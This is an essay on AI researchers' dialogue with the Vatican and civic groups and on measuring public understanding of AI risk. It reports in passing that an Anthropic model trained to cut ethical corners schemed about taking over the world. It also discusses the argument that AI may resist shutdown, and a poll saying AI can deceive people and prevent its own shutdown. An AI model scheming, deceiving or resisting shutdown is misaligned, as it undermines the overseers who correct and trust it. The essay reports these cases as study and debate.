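# AI researchers in dialogue with religious and civic institutions, and what it does for public understanding of AI risk

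## Why AI researchers share a platform with churches and civic bodies

AI researchers increasingly speak in public alongside churches, civic associations and other institutions without technical expertise. In the best-known case, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, joined Pope Leo XIV at the Vatican on 25 May 2026 for the presentation of the pope's encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) on AI. Supporters hope such events will, among other things, help the public understand AI risk.

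AI risk is the chance of serious harm from AI, including harm that is happening now, misuse by people, and loss of human control over AI systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use includes scams, blackmail, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability and loss of human control. Systemic risks, such as damage to the labour market or to people's autonomy, are slower and more diffuse. The most extreme AI risk is existential risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

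AI risk is awkward to explain because it includes both harms that have already happened and harms that have not. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a plain-language page from a United Nations information office, includes sexual deepfakes and loss of control in the same short list. Victims of deepfakes can describe what happened to them. Nobody has yet seen an AI system take power from humanity, so a listener has to weigh arguments and expert disagreement. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Voters face a similar problem and have less time to think about it.

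One reason for researchers to want the public involved is political. In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned in its first report that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities (UN, 2026). Mila, the Quebec AI institute whose founder co-chairs the panel, lists among the report's other central findings that policymakers cannot govern what they do not understand. In a democracy, that concern extends to the people who elect them.

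The other reason is the pressure on the researchers themselves. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) told the Vatican audience that every leading AI company works under commercial and geopolitical pressure, and under "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition", and so needs "informed critics" whom those incentives cannot bend. Olah also argued that computer science cannot settle what character an AI system ought to have, and that religion, philosophy and the wider society have a better claim to answer that question. A company may also improve its reputation by appearing with a pope, and listeners may reasonably consider that.

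### Five forms of engagement

AI researchers and religious and civic institutions work together in several ways, which differ in how many people they reach and whether those people can ask questions.

A joint appearance is a public event at which an AI researcher and representatives of a non-technical institution speak from the same platform. At the Vatican presentation, for example, Olah spoke alongside theologians and cardinals to an audience of Vatican officials, reporters and special guests, according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. People who were not there depended on recordings and news coverage.

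Some dialogues are held in private. The "Minerva Dialogues" have brought church leaders together with executives from Silicon Valley firms, including Google and LinkedIn, for nearly a decade, according to Catholic News Service. Such a meeting may well change what a bishop or an executive thinks, but the public learns of it only through what the participants later say or do.

In a joint statement, researchers and institutions sign one text. AI is a new subject for such statements, and a clear example comes from environmental politics. Christianity Today's *Religious Leaders Join Scientists in Ecological Concerns* (1991) covers a meeting in New York at which eminent scientists and religious leaders signed a five-page statement on the environment. The signers included leaders of several mainline Protestant denominations and representatives of four branches of Judaism. A text that such a varied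 group can sign spreads easily, but it is unlikely to contain much that any of them would dispute.

Deliberative forums involve the public more actively than speeches do. Organisers recruit ordinary people, usually to resemble the population, who then study an issue, question experts and discuss it in groups. Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists several on AI, including a forum on generative AI with Meta, an industry-wide forum on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that DoorDash and Microsoft joined, and a Deliberative Poll in Taiwan on using AI to improve the integrity of information. Deliberative Polls use political scientist James Fishkin's method of surveying participants before and after, which provides evidence of the poll's effects that a speech does not.

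Lastly, congregations and civic groups can use teaching material. *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, from AI and Faith and IST, offers a Christian and a Muslim curriculum of five units each. The full Christian course takes between five and ten hours, and the Muslim course takes at least seven and a half. The facilitator can be a religious leader, someone interested in technology, or anyone willing. Lake Avenue Church in Pasadena and Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland were among the partners that tried out the material, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the work. No AI researcher has to be present, so the course is easy to repeat, and much depends on the facilitator.

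### Telling people, or listening to them

Two ideas of what goes wrong between experts and the public underlie all this work. In the deficit model, people lack facts and will make better judgments once experts supply them. In the dialogue model, experts must also listen, because the public may know things the experts don't and may have good reasons for distrusting them.

Writers on science communication usually trace the deficit model to *The Public Understanding of Science*, a 1985 report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. In it, a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer argued that better public understanding would make the nation more prosperous, improve public and private decisions, and enrich people's lives. The group wrote that scientists must learn to communicate with the public and "consider it their duty to do so". It recommended media training, briefings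 for journalists, public lectures and better public relations.

The group was especially concerned with how people judge risk. It observed that a 1 in 100,000 chance of deformity from a whooping-cough vaccine caused considerable worry, while parents with a known genetic risk would often accept a 1 in 10 chance of having a child with an abnormality. It thought citizens needed some grasp of such numbers to take part in a democracy.

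The "deficit model" label is disputed. *Bodmer 2.0*, a post on the blog publicstatistic, contends that critics widely mischaracterised a document full of practical proposals for engaging politics, industry and the media. The text partly supports that defence. The Royal Society group included the methods and limits of science, along with risk and uncertainty, in what it meant by understanding science. It also denied that wider understanding would automatically produce consensus, and claimed only that decisions would be better informed. But the communication it proposed was one-way. In its summary, the group asks scientists to explain themselves simply and without condescension, but not to find out what people outside science already know.

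In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne showed the harm that omission can do. He drew on in-depth interviews with hill sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. In May 1986, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the British uplands. Scientists and political leaders immediately dismissed the effects as negligible. Six weeks later, on 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and scientists gave assurances that the ban would last about three weeks. When the three weeks ended, the government extended the ban indefinitely. Some 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restriction when Wynne wrote.

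The scientists had based their model on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium chemically and keeps it out of plants. But the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so it kept cycling from the soil to the grass to the lambs and back. The scientists kept advising farmers to hold on to their animals because they expected contamination to fall soon. Farmers who took the advice missed the period in which they had to sell to qualify for compensation.

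The farmers also knew things that would have helped. To test whether the mineral bentonite could bind the caesium, scientists fenced sheep into treated plots on the fellside. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open fells would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

Wynne concluded that people judge a scientific message together with the institution that delivers it and their past dealings with that institution. The Cumbrian farmers lived near the Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread contamination over much the same hills amid great official secrecy, and many of them remembered this. Scientists' overconfidence did further damage, because hill farming had taught the farmers to expect uncertainty. Collins and Pinch (2014), in *The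 science of the lambs*, quote a local farmers' union representative from the time: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

Wynne's study is a limited guide to AI because it is a single case, and one in which the experts were wrong. It is good evidence that confident one-way communication can destroy trust, but weaker evidence that listening produces understanding, since there was no comparison case in which the experts listened better. The farmers were also specialists in sheep and hills, whereas a congregation has no comparable knowledge of how AI models work. Its members may still know a great deal about what AI is doing to their jobs and their children, and they have views about what a good life requires. The case for dialogue about AI depends on how much of the subject concerns these effects and values. Olah assumed in his speech at the Vatican that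 a large part of it does.

The dialogue model reached official British policy in 2000, when a House of Lords committee published *Science and Society*. Down To Earth's *Demystifying science* recounts how mad cow disease had by then shaken public confidence in scientific advice to government. Lord Jenkin, who chaired the inquiry, told the House of Lords (2001) that the committee had found a public with an appetite for science but also "a crisis of trust" in what scientists said. The committee wanted "a new mood of dialogue" to replace one-way instruction. It also warned experts against treating a public question as purely scientific, because people who seem to be rejecting the science may be objecting to how experts have shut out their other concerns.

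Wynne was one of the committee's two specialist advisers, so its report is not wholly independent support for Wynne's view. The older idea also persisted. In the same House of Lords debate, the fertility scientist Lord Winston praised the report, then said that people often object less to science once somebody has explained the issues clearly. That claim is close to the deficit model, and it may sometimes be true.

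Forty years after Bodmer, the Royal Society returned to the subject in a 2026 report. It found that public engagement had shifted dramatically towards dialogue, but that many of the problems of 1985 still felt relevant. In the British survey it drew on, three-fifths of respondents felt they heard too little about science, and the public also wanted more dialogue.

### Two precedents

Scientists warned churches and civic groups about a dangerous technology long before AI. After Hiroshima, many of those who had built the atomic bomb felt a civic duty to educate the country, according to the American Physical Society. They were already in contact across the wartime laboratories and were ready to respond when the May-Johnson bill on atomic energy reached Congress in October 1945.

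They worked partly through the National Committee on Atomic Information, a clearing house that opened in 1945. *National Committee on Atomic Information Records* (Kerwin, 2012), a guide to the committee's papers at the Library of Congress, describes how it used press work, radio and a speakers' bureau to try to explain atomic energy in nontechnical language. The cooperating organisations included the Federal Council of the Churches of Christ in America, the National Council of Jewish Women, the League of Women Voters and the two major union federations.

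The National Committee on Atomic Information mixed teaching with advocacy. Its pamphlet *12 Atomic Facts* (1947) combined photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki with an account of the movement for world control of atomic energy. Albert Einstein supported a related drive to raise $1 million, and in a letter of December 1946 he wrote of scientists' responsibility to bring citizens "an understanding of the simple facts of atomic energy and its implications". This was an optimistic version of the deficit model, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) calls the scientists naive for assuming that a public with enough information would act on it. The committee dissolved in 1948, leaving some 29,500 items of correspondence, speeches and clippings. These show how much work the committee did, but it is much harder to tell from them what its audiences learned.

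The second precedent began in the late 1980s, when James Parks Morton, dean of the Cathedral of St. John the Divine in New York, and a colleague tried and failed to interest senior American religious leaders in the environment. Morton (1997) recalls in *Religion and Sustainability* that "eyes glazed" at several polite meetings and that there was confusion over whether "stewardship" meant raising money. So they decided to "lead with the enemy", and the astronomer Carl Sagan recruited distinguished scientists to make the plea in the clergy's place.

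Their appeal went out in November 1989 and came before a forum of about 1,200 people in Moscow in January 1990. Morton counts 34 scientists and about 300 religious signers, and the Los Angeles Times (1994) also reports 34 scientists. Silene's *An Appeal for Joint Commitment in Science and Religion* instead lists 22 scientists and 271 spiritual leaders from 83 countries.

The scientists mainly wanted moral commitment from religion. In the text, reproduced in Tiger Freethinkers' *Science, Religion and the Environment* (2013), they argue that people take better care of what they hold sacred, and that religious teaching has a proven power over personal conduct. They also call for "a much wider and deeper understanding of science and technology". But an appeal like this could win the moral commitment it seeks and still leave congregations knowing little more about the ozone layer.

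In June 1991 scientists including the biologist E.O. Wilson and the climate researcher James Hansen briefed 24 religious leaders in New York. This led to a permanent body, the National Religious Partnership for the Environment, with Catholic, Jewish, mainline Protestant and evangelical partners. Each partner received $250,000 a year for three years. By 1997 Morton, who chaired the partnership, claimed direct involvement with 50,000 local congregations and reported moving testimonies from some of them. Although he had reason to promote the partnership, he also complained of inertia and a lost sense of urgency. Neither the number of congregations nor the testimonies can establish how much the average worshipper understood.

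### The claim in five steps

Public understanding of AI risk here includes knowing how a harm could come about and why experts disagree, not just having heard that AI is dangerous. For one of these encounters to improve that understanding, five things have to happen.

1. **The message is heard.** People must come across it, in the hall or through the news, a sermon or a study group. What reaches them must also be about the risk. A report that carries the pope's photograph and drops the argument does not count.

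2. **The speaker is believed.** The Cumbrian farmers heard every announcement and stopped trusting the people who made them. The 2026 Royal Society report puts British trust in university scientists at 87%, with scientists in industry less well trusted, and many leading AI researchers work in industry. A church or civic body might lend them credibility. It might also lose some of its own.

3. **The content is grasped.** A listener can trust a speaker entirely and go home with nothing but a feeling of alarm.

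4. **Views are revised for good reasons.** Someone who worries more about AI only because a bishop does has changed position without learning anything about AI. The right revision can also be downwards, for a person who began with exaggerated fears.

5. **The change lasts or spreads.** A shift that fades within weeks, and that nobody passes on, does little for a public most of whom never attended.

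A weak step anywhere limits the whole process. If, for illustration, half the people who reached each of the five steps completed it, about three in a hundred of the intended audience would complete them all.

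## What it means to understand AI risk

It is easy to count the people who attend a talk, but harder to find out whether they understood it and changed their minds for good reasons. Pollsters often ask about people's concern, probability estimates or policy views instead.

### Six different measures

Awareness is whether a person has heard of a risk or names it unprompted. Factual knowledge is the ability to answer questions that have right answers. A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to a harmful outcome, while worry is how much that outcome troubles them. Priority is how much attention they think society should give the risk compared with other problems. Support for a policy is whether they favour a particular response.

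Three questionnaires provide a real example of each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) is based on interviews with 2,000 American adults. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard.

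| Measure | Question, shortened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Before today, how much had you heard about arguments that advanced AI could pose an existential risk? | Kestin and Soares |
| Factual knowledge | Can AI already do each of these things? If not, when will it, if ever? | Bryson Gillette |
| Risk estimate | What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or a comparable loss of power? | Grace and colleagues |
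| Worry | How concerned are you about the long-term impacts of AI on society? | Bryson Gillette |
| Priority | Do you agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war? | Kestin and Soares |
| Support for a policy | Do you support an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until developers prove it safe? | Bryson Gillette |

Researchers sometimes measure concern about AI risk but call it awareness. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), for example, measured "explicit AI risk awareness" by asking participants how concerned they were about 12 kinds of risk. Someone who had studied one of those risks closely and judged it minor would therefore score as unaware of it.

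Worry about a risk combines judgments about its likelihood and its severity. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern 11 scenarios deserved, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The survey team acknowledges that it cannot tell whether people chose a scenario because they thought it especially likely or especially disastrous.

Even forecasting specialists can misdescribe a survey result. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, asked panellists to predict what share of their colleagues would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as experts giving rapid progress a 23% chance, then corrected the wording after readers objected.

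### Two listeners

Suppose two people attend the same talk about loss of control over AI. Both arrive thinking there is a 5% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe.

The first listener leaves saying 40% and cannot explain why. The second still says 5%, but can now state the argument that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off, and so might resist human control even though nobody designed it to. The second listener can also give a serious objection, that future AI systems may be tools with no goals of their own.

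Only the second listener has gained understanding, but a survey of risk estimates would show a rise of 35 percentage points for the first and no change for the second.

People take most of what they know on trust, and it can be reasonable to adopt an expert's estimate without following the reasoning. This works best when experts broadly agree, since it then matters little which of them a person hears. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists risk estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and 99.9% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Because these estimates differ so much, a listener who adopts the speaker's number is relying on whoever chose the speaker.

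The second listener hasn't yet shown full understanding either, because a person can recite an argument perfectly and still dismiss it because the conclusion is unwelcome. It would help to ask which step the listener doubts and what evidence would change their estimate of the risk. Someone who answers "I doubt these systems will have lasting goals, and I'd worry more if tests showed them resisting shutdown" has both learned the argument and weighed it.

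### Why nobody can mark the estimates

We can't check whether people's estimates of extinction risk have become more accurate, though that would be a simpler test of understanding. Weather forecasts can be checked because they are made repeatedly. If forecasters give a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about thirty of them. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to compare the estimates with the outcome.

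Avoiding a catastrophe would not do much to show which estimate was better, either. Suppose both listeners were estimating the risk of a catastrophe by 2100, and none occurs. The listener who said 5% had given that outcome a 95% chance, and the one who said 40% had given it a 60% chance. The result would favour the lower estimate by 0.95 to 0.60, or about 1.6 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

Experts cannot supply the right answer either, because they disagree. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered the version of the extinction question shown in the table. Their median answer was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, as Kauk (2026) points out in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose answers had a median of 10% and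 varied far less than the researchers' did. Someone who asks a chatbot may therefore think the matter is more settled than it is.

Grace and colleagues also asked a separate group of 661 researchers about extinction or a similar loss of power caused specifically by human inability to control AI. This cannot be more likely than the same outcome caused by AI in any way, yet the group gave a higher median, 10%, and a higher mean, 19.4%, than those asked the broader question. The figures therefore look more like impressions than calculations, although each researcher may have been consistent, since different people answered the two versions.

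Laypeople's estimates can be far less stable. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other rare events. A before-and-after survey could therefore show a large change in estimates merely because the speaker mentioned the odds of being struck by lightning.

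The 2023 survey is now dated because the field has changed a great deal since, and only 15% of those invited took part. AI Impacts, which organised it, ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described those results as "coming soon".

Experts still disagree in later surveys by other groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes an example in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, while another quarter gave only 30%. A single proof would settle that question, but no comparable event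 can show who was right about the probability of extinction.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, read one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. They still disagreed, most of all about the probability of the worst outcomes. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record to base an estimate on, such as AI systems pursuing unintended goals, than about risks that have one, such as cybercrime.

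These figures are also easy to misread, because "catastrophe" has no fixed meaning. For Saeri and colleagues, it could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it means the death of more than 10% of the world's population. A listener who hears that "experts see a 10% risk of catastrophe" needs to know which definition the speaker is using.

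A single number may be the wrong way to answer a question about AI risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. A player knows that one side has a star on it and that as many as four sides might. The player could reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident to be of rolling a star, and 4/6 when asked whether a star could come up. The answers differ because the player doesn't know how many sides have stars, and CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly of this kind. If so, a listener who gives a wide range and can explain what nobody knows may understand the risk better than one who says 12%.

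### Do sceptical experts lack information?

Experts might disagree because they have read different things. In that case better communication could bring them together, and perhaps the public too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked into this with a survey of 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

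The answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw advanced AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop drives such as self-preservation.

Of the experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a danger deserves professional attention and that other people exaggerate it. This is a good reason to measure how much priority people give a risk separately from how large they think it is.

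Field also asked how well the experts knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the claim that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The second listener's argument relies on it. Only 21% of the experts said they knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The less familiar they were with it, the more they tended to think people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

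The evidence for that explanation is weak. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The experts rated their own familiarity, and only about 10% of those invited responded. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The more concerned experts also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

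Field also gave each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Participants' opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts were too small to be conclusive. Reading one short text is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptical experts will be persuaded once someone explains the argument.

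About half of the experts (51%) expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although far fewer knew the term "instrumental convergence" well. A vocabulary test would therefore miss people who have the idea but don't know the term.

### Testing understanding without an agreed probability

Understanding of AI risk can be tested without a correct value for the probability of extinction, just as examiners can mark essays on the causes of the First World War while historians still disagree about them. There are at least four ways to test it.

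The simplest way to measure understanding is to ask factual questions. In a poll, Bryson Gillette scored respondents out of 16 on what AI can and cannot currently do. About a quarter got 12 or more right, and just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people. The poll also shows why researchers should not rely on people's own ratings of what they know. High scorers were more likely than others to want strict regulation. But among people who described their knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, which was closer to the 39% among low scorers than to the share among high scorers.

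Questions based on realistic situations can test knowledge without requiring technical terms, so a member of a congregation who has never heard the word "alignment" could do well on them. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) tested whether 960 people in the United States could recognise failures, and the risks that followed, in scenarios based on real incidents.

Another method is to ask people to explain in their own words how a particular harm could come about, then give the best objection. Graders should not know whether an answer was written before or after the event, or what the writer thinks of AI. Ideally, graders would come from both of Field's clusters, so that someone who sees AI as a controllable tool judges whether the summary of that position is fair.

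Researchers can also check whether people can tell kinds of risk apart. A criminal who uses AI to write malware and an AI system that deceives its own developers are different problems with different remedies. Some risks fit more than one category. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in two of theirs. A fair test would therefore use clear cases or give credit for explaining the overlap.

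Finally, a test of understanding can include a question about how much experts disagree. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers in the 2023 survey, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Someone who leaves a talk believing that nearly all AI researchers expect disaster, or that hardly any take the possibility seriously, is wrong about what researchers believe, whatever the true risk may be.

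### Who decides which risks count

Anyone who writes a test of how well people understand AI risk has to choose its subjects, and that choice reflects a view about which risks matter. Someone who knows in detail how hiring software can discriminate might fail a test about superintelligence, and vice versa. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a similar complaint from critics of surveys about extinction from AI, who say that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

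The Bryson Gillette poll, published by a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, is open to this objection. According to its scoring, AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, but cannot feel genuine emotions. A respondent who thinks "deceive" wrongly implies intention, or who regards machine emotion as an open question in philosophy, would lose marks for a defensible opinion. If some of the correct answers are alarming, people who already find AI alarming are also more likely to choose them. The link between high scores and support for regulation may therefore partly reflect the choice of questions.

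Using expert opinion as the standard for understanding would also bring in values. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate possible AI developments, drawn from a list of 71. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a development was good overall. More facts might narrow the gap in perceived risks and benefits, but how much weight to give risk is a value judgment that can't be marked right or wrong.

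AI researchers may be inclined to overlook this. In the 2023 survey, 55% of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Some of those concerns surely do. But a researcher who designs a test of public understanding on that assumption may count every remaining worry as a failure to learn, which would repeat the mistake of the scientists who advised the Cumbrian sheep farmers.

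The objection is right that no neutral list of risks exists, but that is a reason to design tests more openly rather than abandon them. Researchers can report separate scores for present harms, misuse and loss of control, so that readers can apply their own priorities. They can also write the questions with people who disagree about AI and publish them before the event. Asking people to restate both sides also makes the results depend less on the test-writer's opinion, because people can do this well whatever their own position.

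### A checklist for studies

Before claiming that an event improved understanding of AI risk, a research team should have done the following:

1. Tested the same people before and after the event, along with comparable people who did not take part.
2. Included questions with defensible right answers, instead of relying on how informed or confident people feel.
3. Asked people to explain how a harm could come about and to give the best objection, with graders who do not know which answers came after the event.
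4. Covered more than one kind of risk and reported the results separately.
5. Asked how far experts disagree.
6. Recorded risk estimates, worry, priority and policy support separately, without treating a rise or a fall in any of them as a gain in understanding.
7. Asked those who changed their minds what persuaded them.
8. Repeated the test some weeks later.

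## The Vatican and AI researchers

The Vatican has talked with AI researchers and technology executives since 2016, mostly in private. The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican's Work*, a profile of Bishop Paul Tighe, traces the contact to a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. Executives there, including LinkedIn co-founder and early OpenAI investor Reid Hoffman, asked Éric Salobir, a French priest, how they could reach the Vatican. "They wanted to alert us to something that was coming," Tighe recalls. The executives were interested in faith traditions generally, but the Catholic Church had a headquarters they could go to.

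### The Minerva Dialogues

The Minerva Dialogues, an annual event, began with a meeting in a Dominican library beside the church of Santa Maria sopra Minerva in Rome. Francis (2023), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, described scientists, engineers, business leaders, lawyers and philosophers meeting with Vatican officials, theologians and ethicists. He said their aim was to study the social and cultural impact of digital technologies, particularly AI, and to raise awareness of it.

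Any such awareness was largely confined to the attendees. The Dialogues have no website and follow the Chatham House rule, according to Religion News Service's *The Catholic Church wants to have a say* (2024). Under that rule, people may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and senior Microsoft executive Kevin Scott have attended, but neither has spoken much about it, Elias Wachtel reported in The Atlantic in April 2026.

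A few participants have described the sessions. Hoffman told Wachtel about a discussion of whether AI could one day be trusted with criminal sentencing. Hoffman thought AI might make better judges than people once engineers had solved the technical problems. A Catholic participant then asked whether humans have a right to be judged by other humans. Tighe remembers thinking, during a session on AI in medical diagnosis, that the technology would be "great for some" but would deepen existing inequalities unless health systems became fairer.

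Both stories fit the dialogue model, but they are recollections by people who value the meetings, and they concern the proper uses of AI more than how it might go wrong. Meghan Sullivan, a Catholic philosopher who has attended, told Wachtel that some technology leaders treat Catholicism as a stand-in for ordinary people's worries about AI. It is a poor one because bishops and theologians are not a representative sample of the public, and executives could ask ordinary people directly.

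Anthropic staff have also met Catholic thinkers outside the Dialogues. The clearest sign of influence is in Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to have. Three Catholics contributed to the latest version. One was Tighe, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2026), and another was Brendan McGuire, a parish priest in Silicon Valley with graduate training in computer science.

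Olah had explained a training problem to McGuire. In earlier research, when Anthropic allowed Claude to cut ethical corners, the model later behaved far worse, even scheming about taking over the world. Olah theorizes that a model trained this way comes to treat itself as an immoral character and behaves accordingly. McGuire suggested teaching Claude the Catholic idea of mercy, in which good people can sin and be forgiven. Olah was still considering the suggestion when The Atlantic published its article.

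At least one priest, McGuire, understood a difficult idea in AI safety well enough to propose a remedy. But he had a relevant degree and had been talking to developers for years, so we shouldn't assume that a parishioner who watches a speech would understand it as well.

### Two public texts

In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican bioethics body, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. The signers endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. GCatholic's *Papal Speeches* lists Pope Francis's address to a Rome Call meeting in January 2023. The Rome Call gave companies a public standard that others could hold them to, but it did little to explain AI risk. Few people would object to its principles, and a reader could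 agree with all six without learning how an AI system fails.

On 12 September 2025, the Vatican's World Meeting on Human Fraternity held 15 roundtables around Rome, one of them on AI. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges 'covenant of humanity'* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the physicist and Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark, and the musician will.i.am took part in the AI roundtable.

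One copy of the group's appeal, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), lists its 18 drafters. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan theologian who advises the Vatican on AI, was the scientific coordinator. Besides the three at the table, the drafters included Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Abeba Birhane, a researcher known for work on AI's present harms. Three more people signed the appeal, including the Nobel laureates Giorgio Parisi and Maria Ressa.

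The appeal *Fraternity in the age of AI* (2025) addresses both sides of the dispute over whether AI's present harms or its future risks deserve attention. It says AI is "already causing significant harm" and lists widening inequality, concentrated power and environmental damage. It also calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public has clearly consented. It opposes legal personhood for AI and any AI system that makes life-or-death decisions, and it calls for a binding treaty.

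Six weeks later, that condition on superintelligence reappeared almost word for word in a statement signed by more than 1,000 experts and public figures, quoted in The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Hinton, Russell and Bengio signed it, and Benanti endorsed it, according to a report carried by SpaceDaily. The wider campaign may have taken up a demand made at the Vatican meeting, or the campaigners may have brought their demand to the Vatican first. The second is at least as likely, since Tegmark was a drafter.

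Neither possibility is much evidence about public understanding. The appeal forbids "uncontrollable systems" but does not explain how a system becomes uncontrollable or why some experts doubt that it will happen. The drafters refer readers to an international scientific report for an account of the risks. They also ask scientists to try harder to explain AI's limits and dangers to the public, which suggests they did not think a list of red lines would explain them.

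Tegmark told Religion News Service he would be "delighted" if the pope wrote an encyclical making clear that AI should be "our tool, not our master". The pope published an encyclical eight months later. Angelus News (2026) reports that the drafting had begun in July 2025, two months before the roundtable, so the researchers did not cause the pope to start it, though they may have affected what went into it.

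Leo also approved a new commission on AI on 12 May 2026 (de Carvalho, 2026, *Pope approves creation of interdicasterial commission on artificial intelligence*). "Interdicasterial" means involving several dicasteries, the Vatican's equivalent of ministries. The members come from Vatican departments and academies, so the commission coordinates the Church's own work on AI rather than serving as another meeting place for researchers and clergy.

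### The presentation of 25 May 2026

Leo became the first pope to personally present an encyclical when he presented *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") in the Vatican's Synod Hall. The hall holds about 380 people, and Vatican officials, diplomats and academics took most of the places, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Few people there were representative of ordinary parishioners. Journalists also attended, and the Vatican streamed the event online.

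Aleteia's *What did Anthropic cofounder say at the encyclical presentation?* (2026) describes the speakers sitting at a long table, with the pope on a raised seat in the middle and Olah in the last place. Three were cardinals: Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State, who moderated; Víctor Manuel Fernández, head of the doctrinal department; and Michael Czerny, head of the department for human development. Two were theologians, Anna Rowlands of Durham University and Leocadie Lushombo of the Jesuit School of Theology in California. Olah, an atheist who leads Anthropic's research into what happens inside AI models, was the only speaker from the technology industry.

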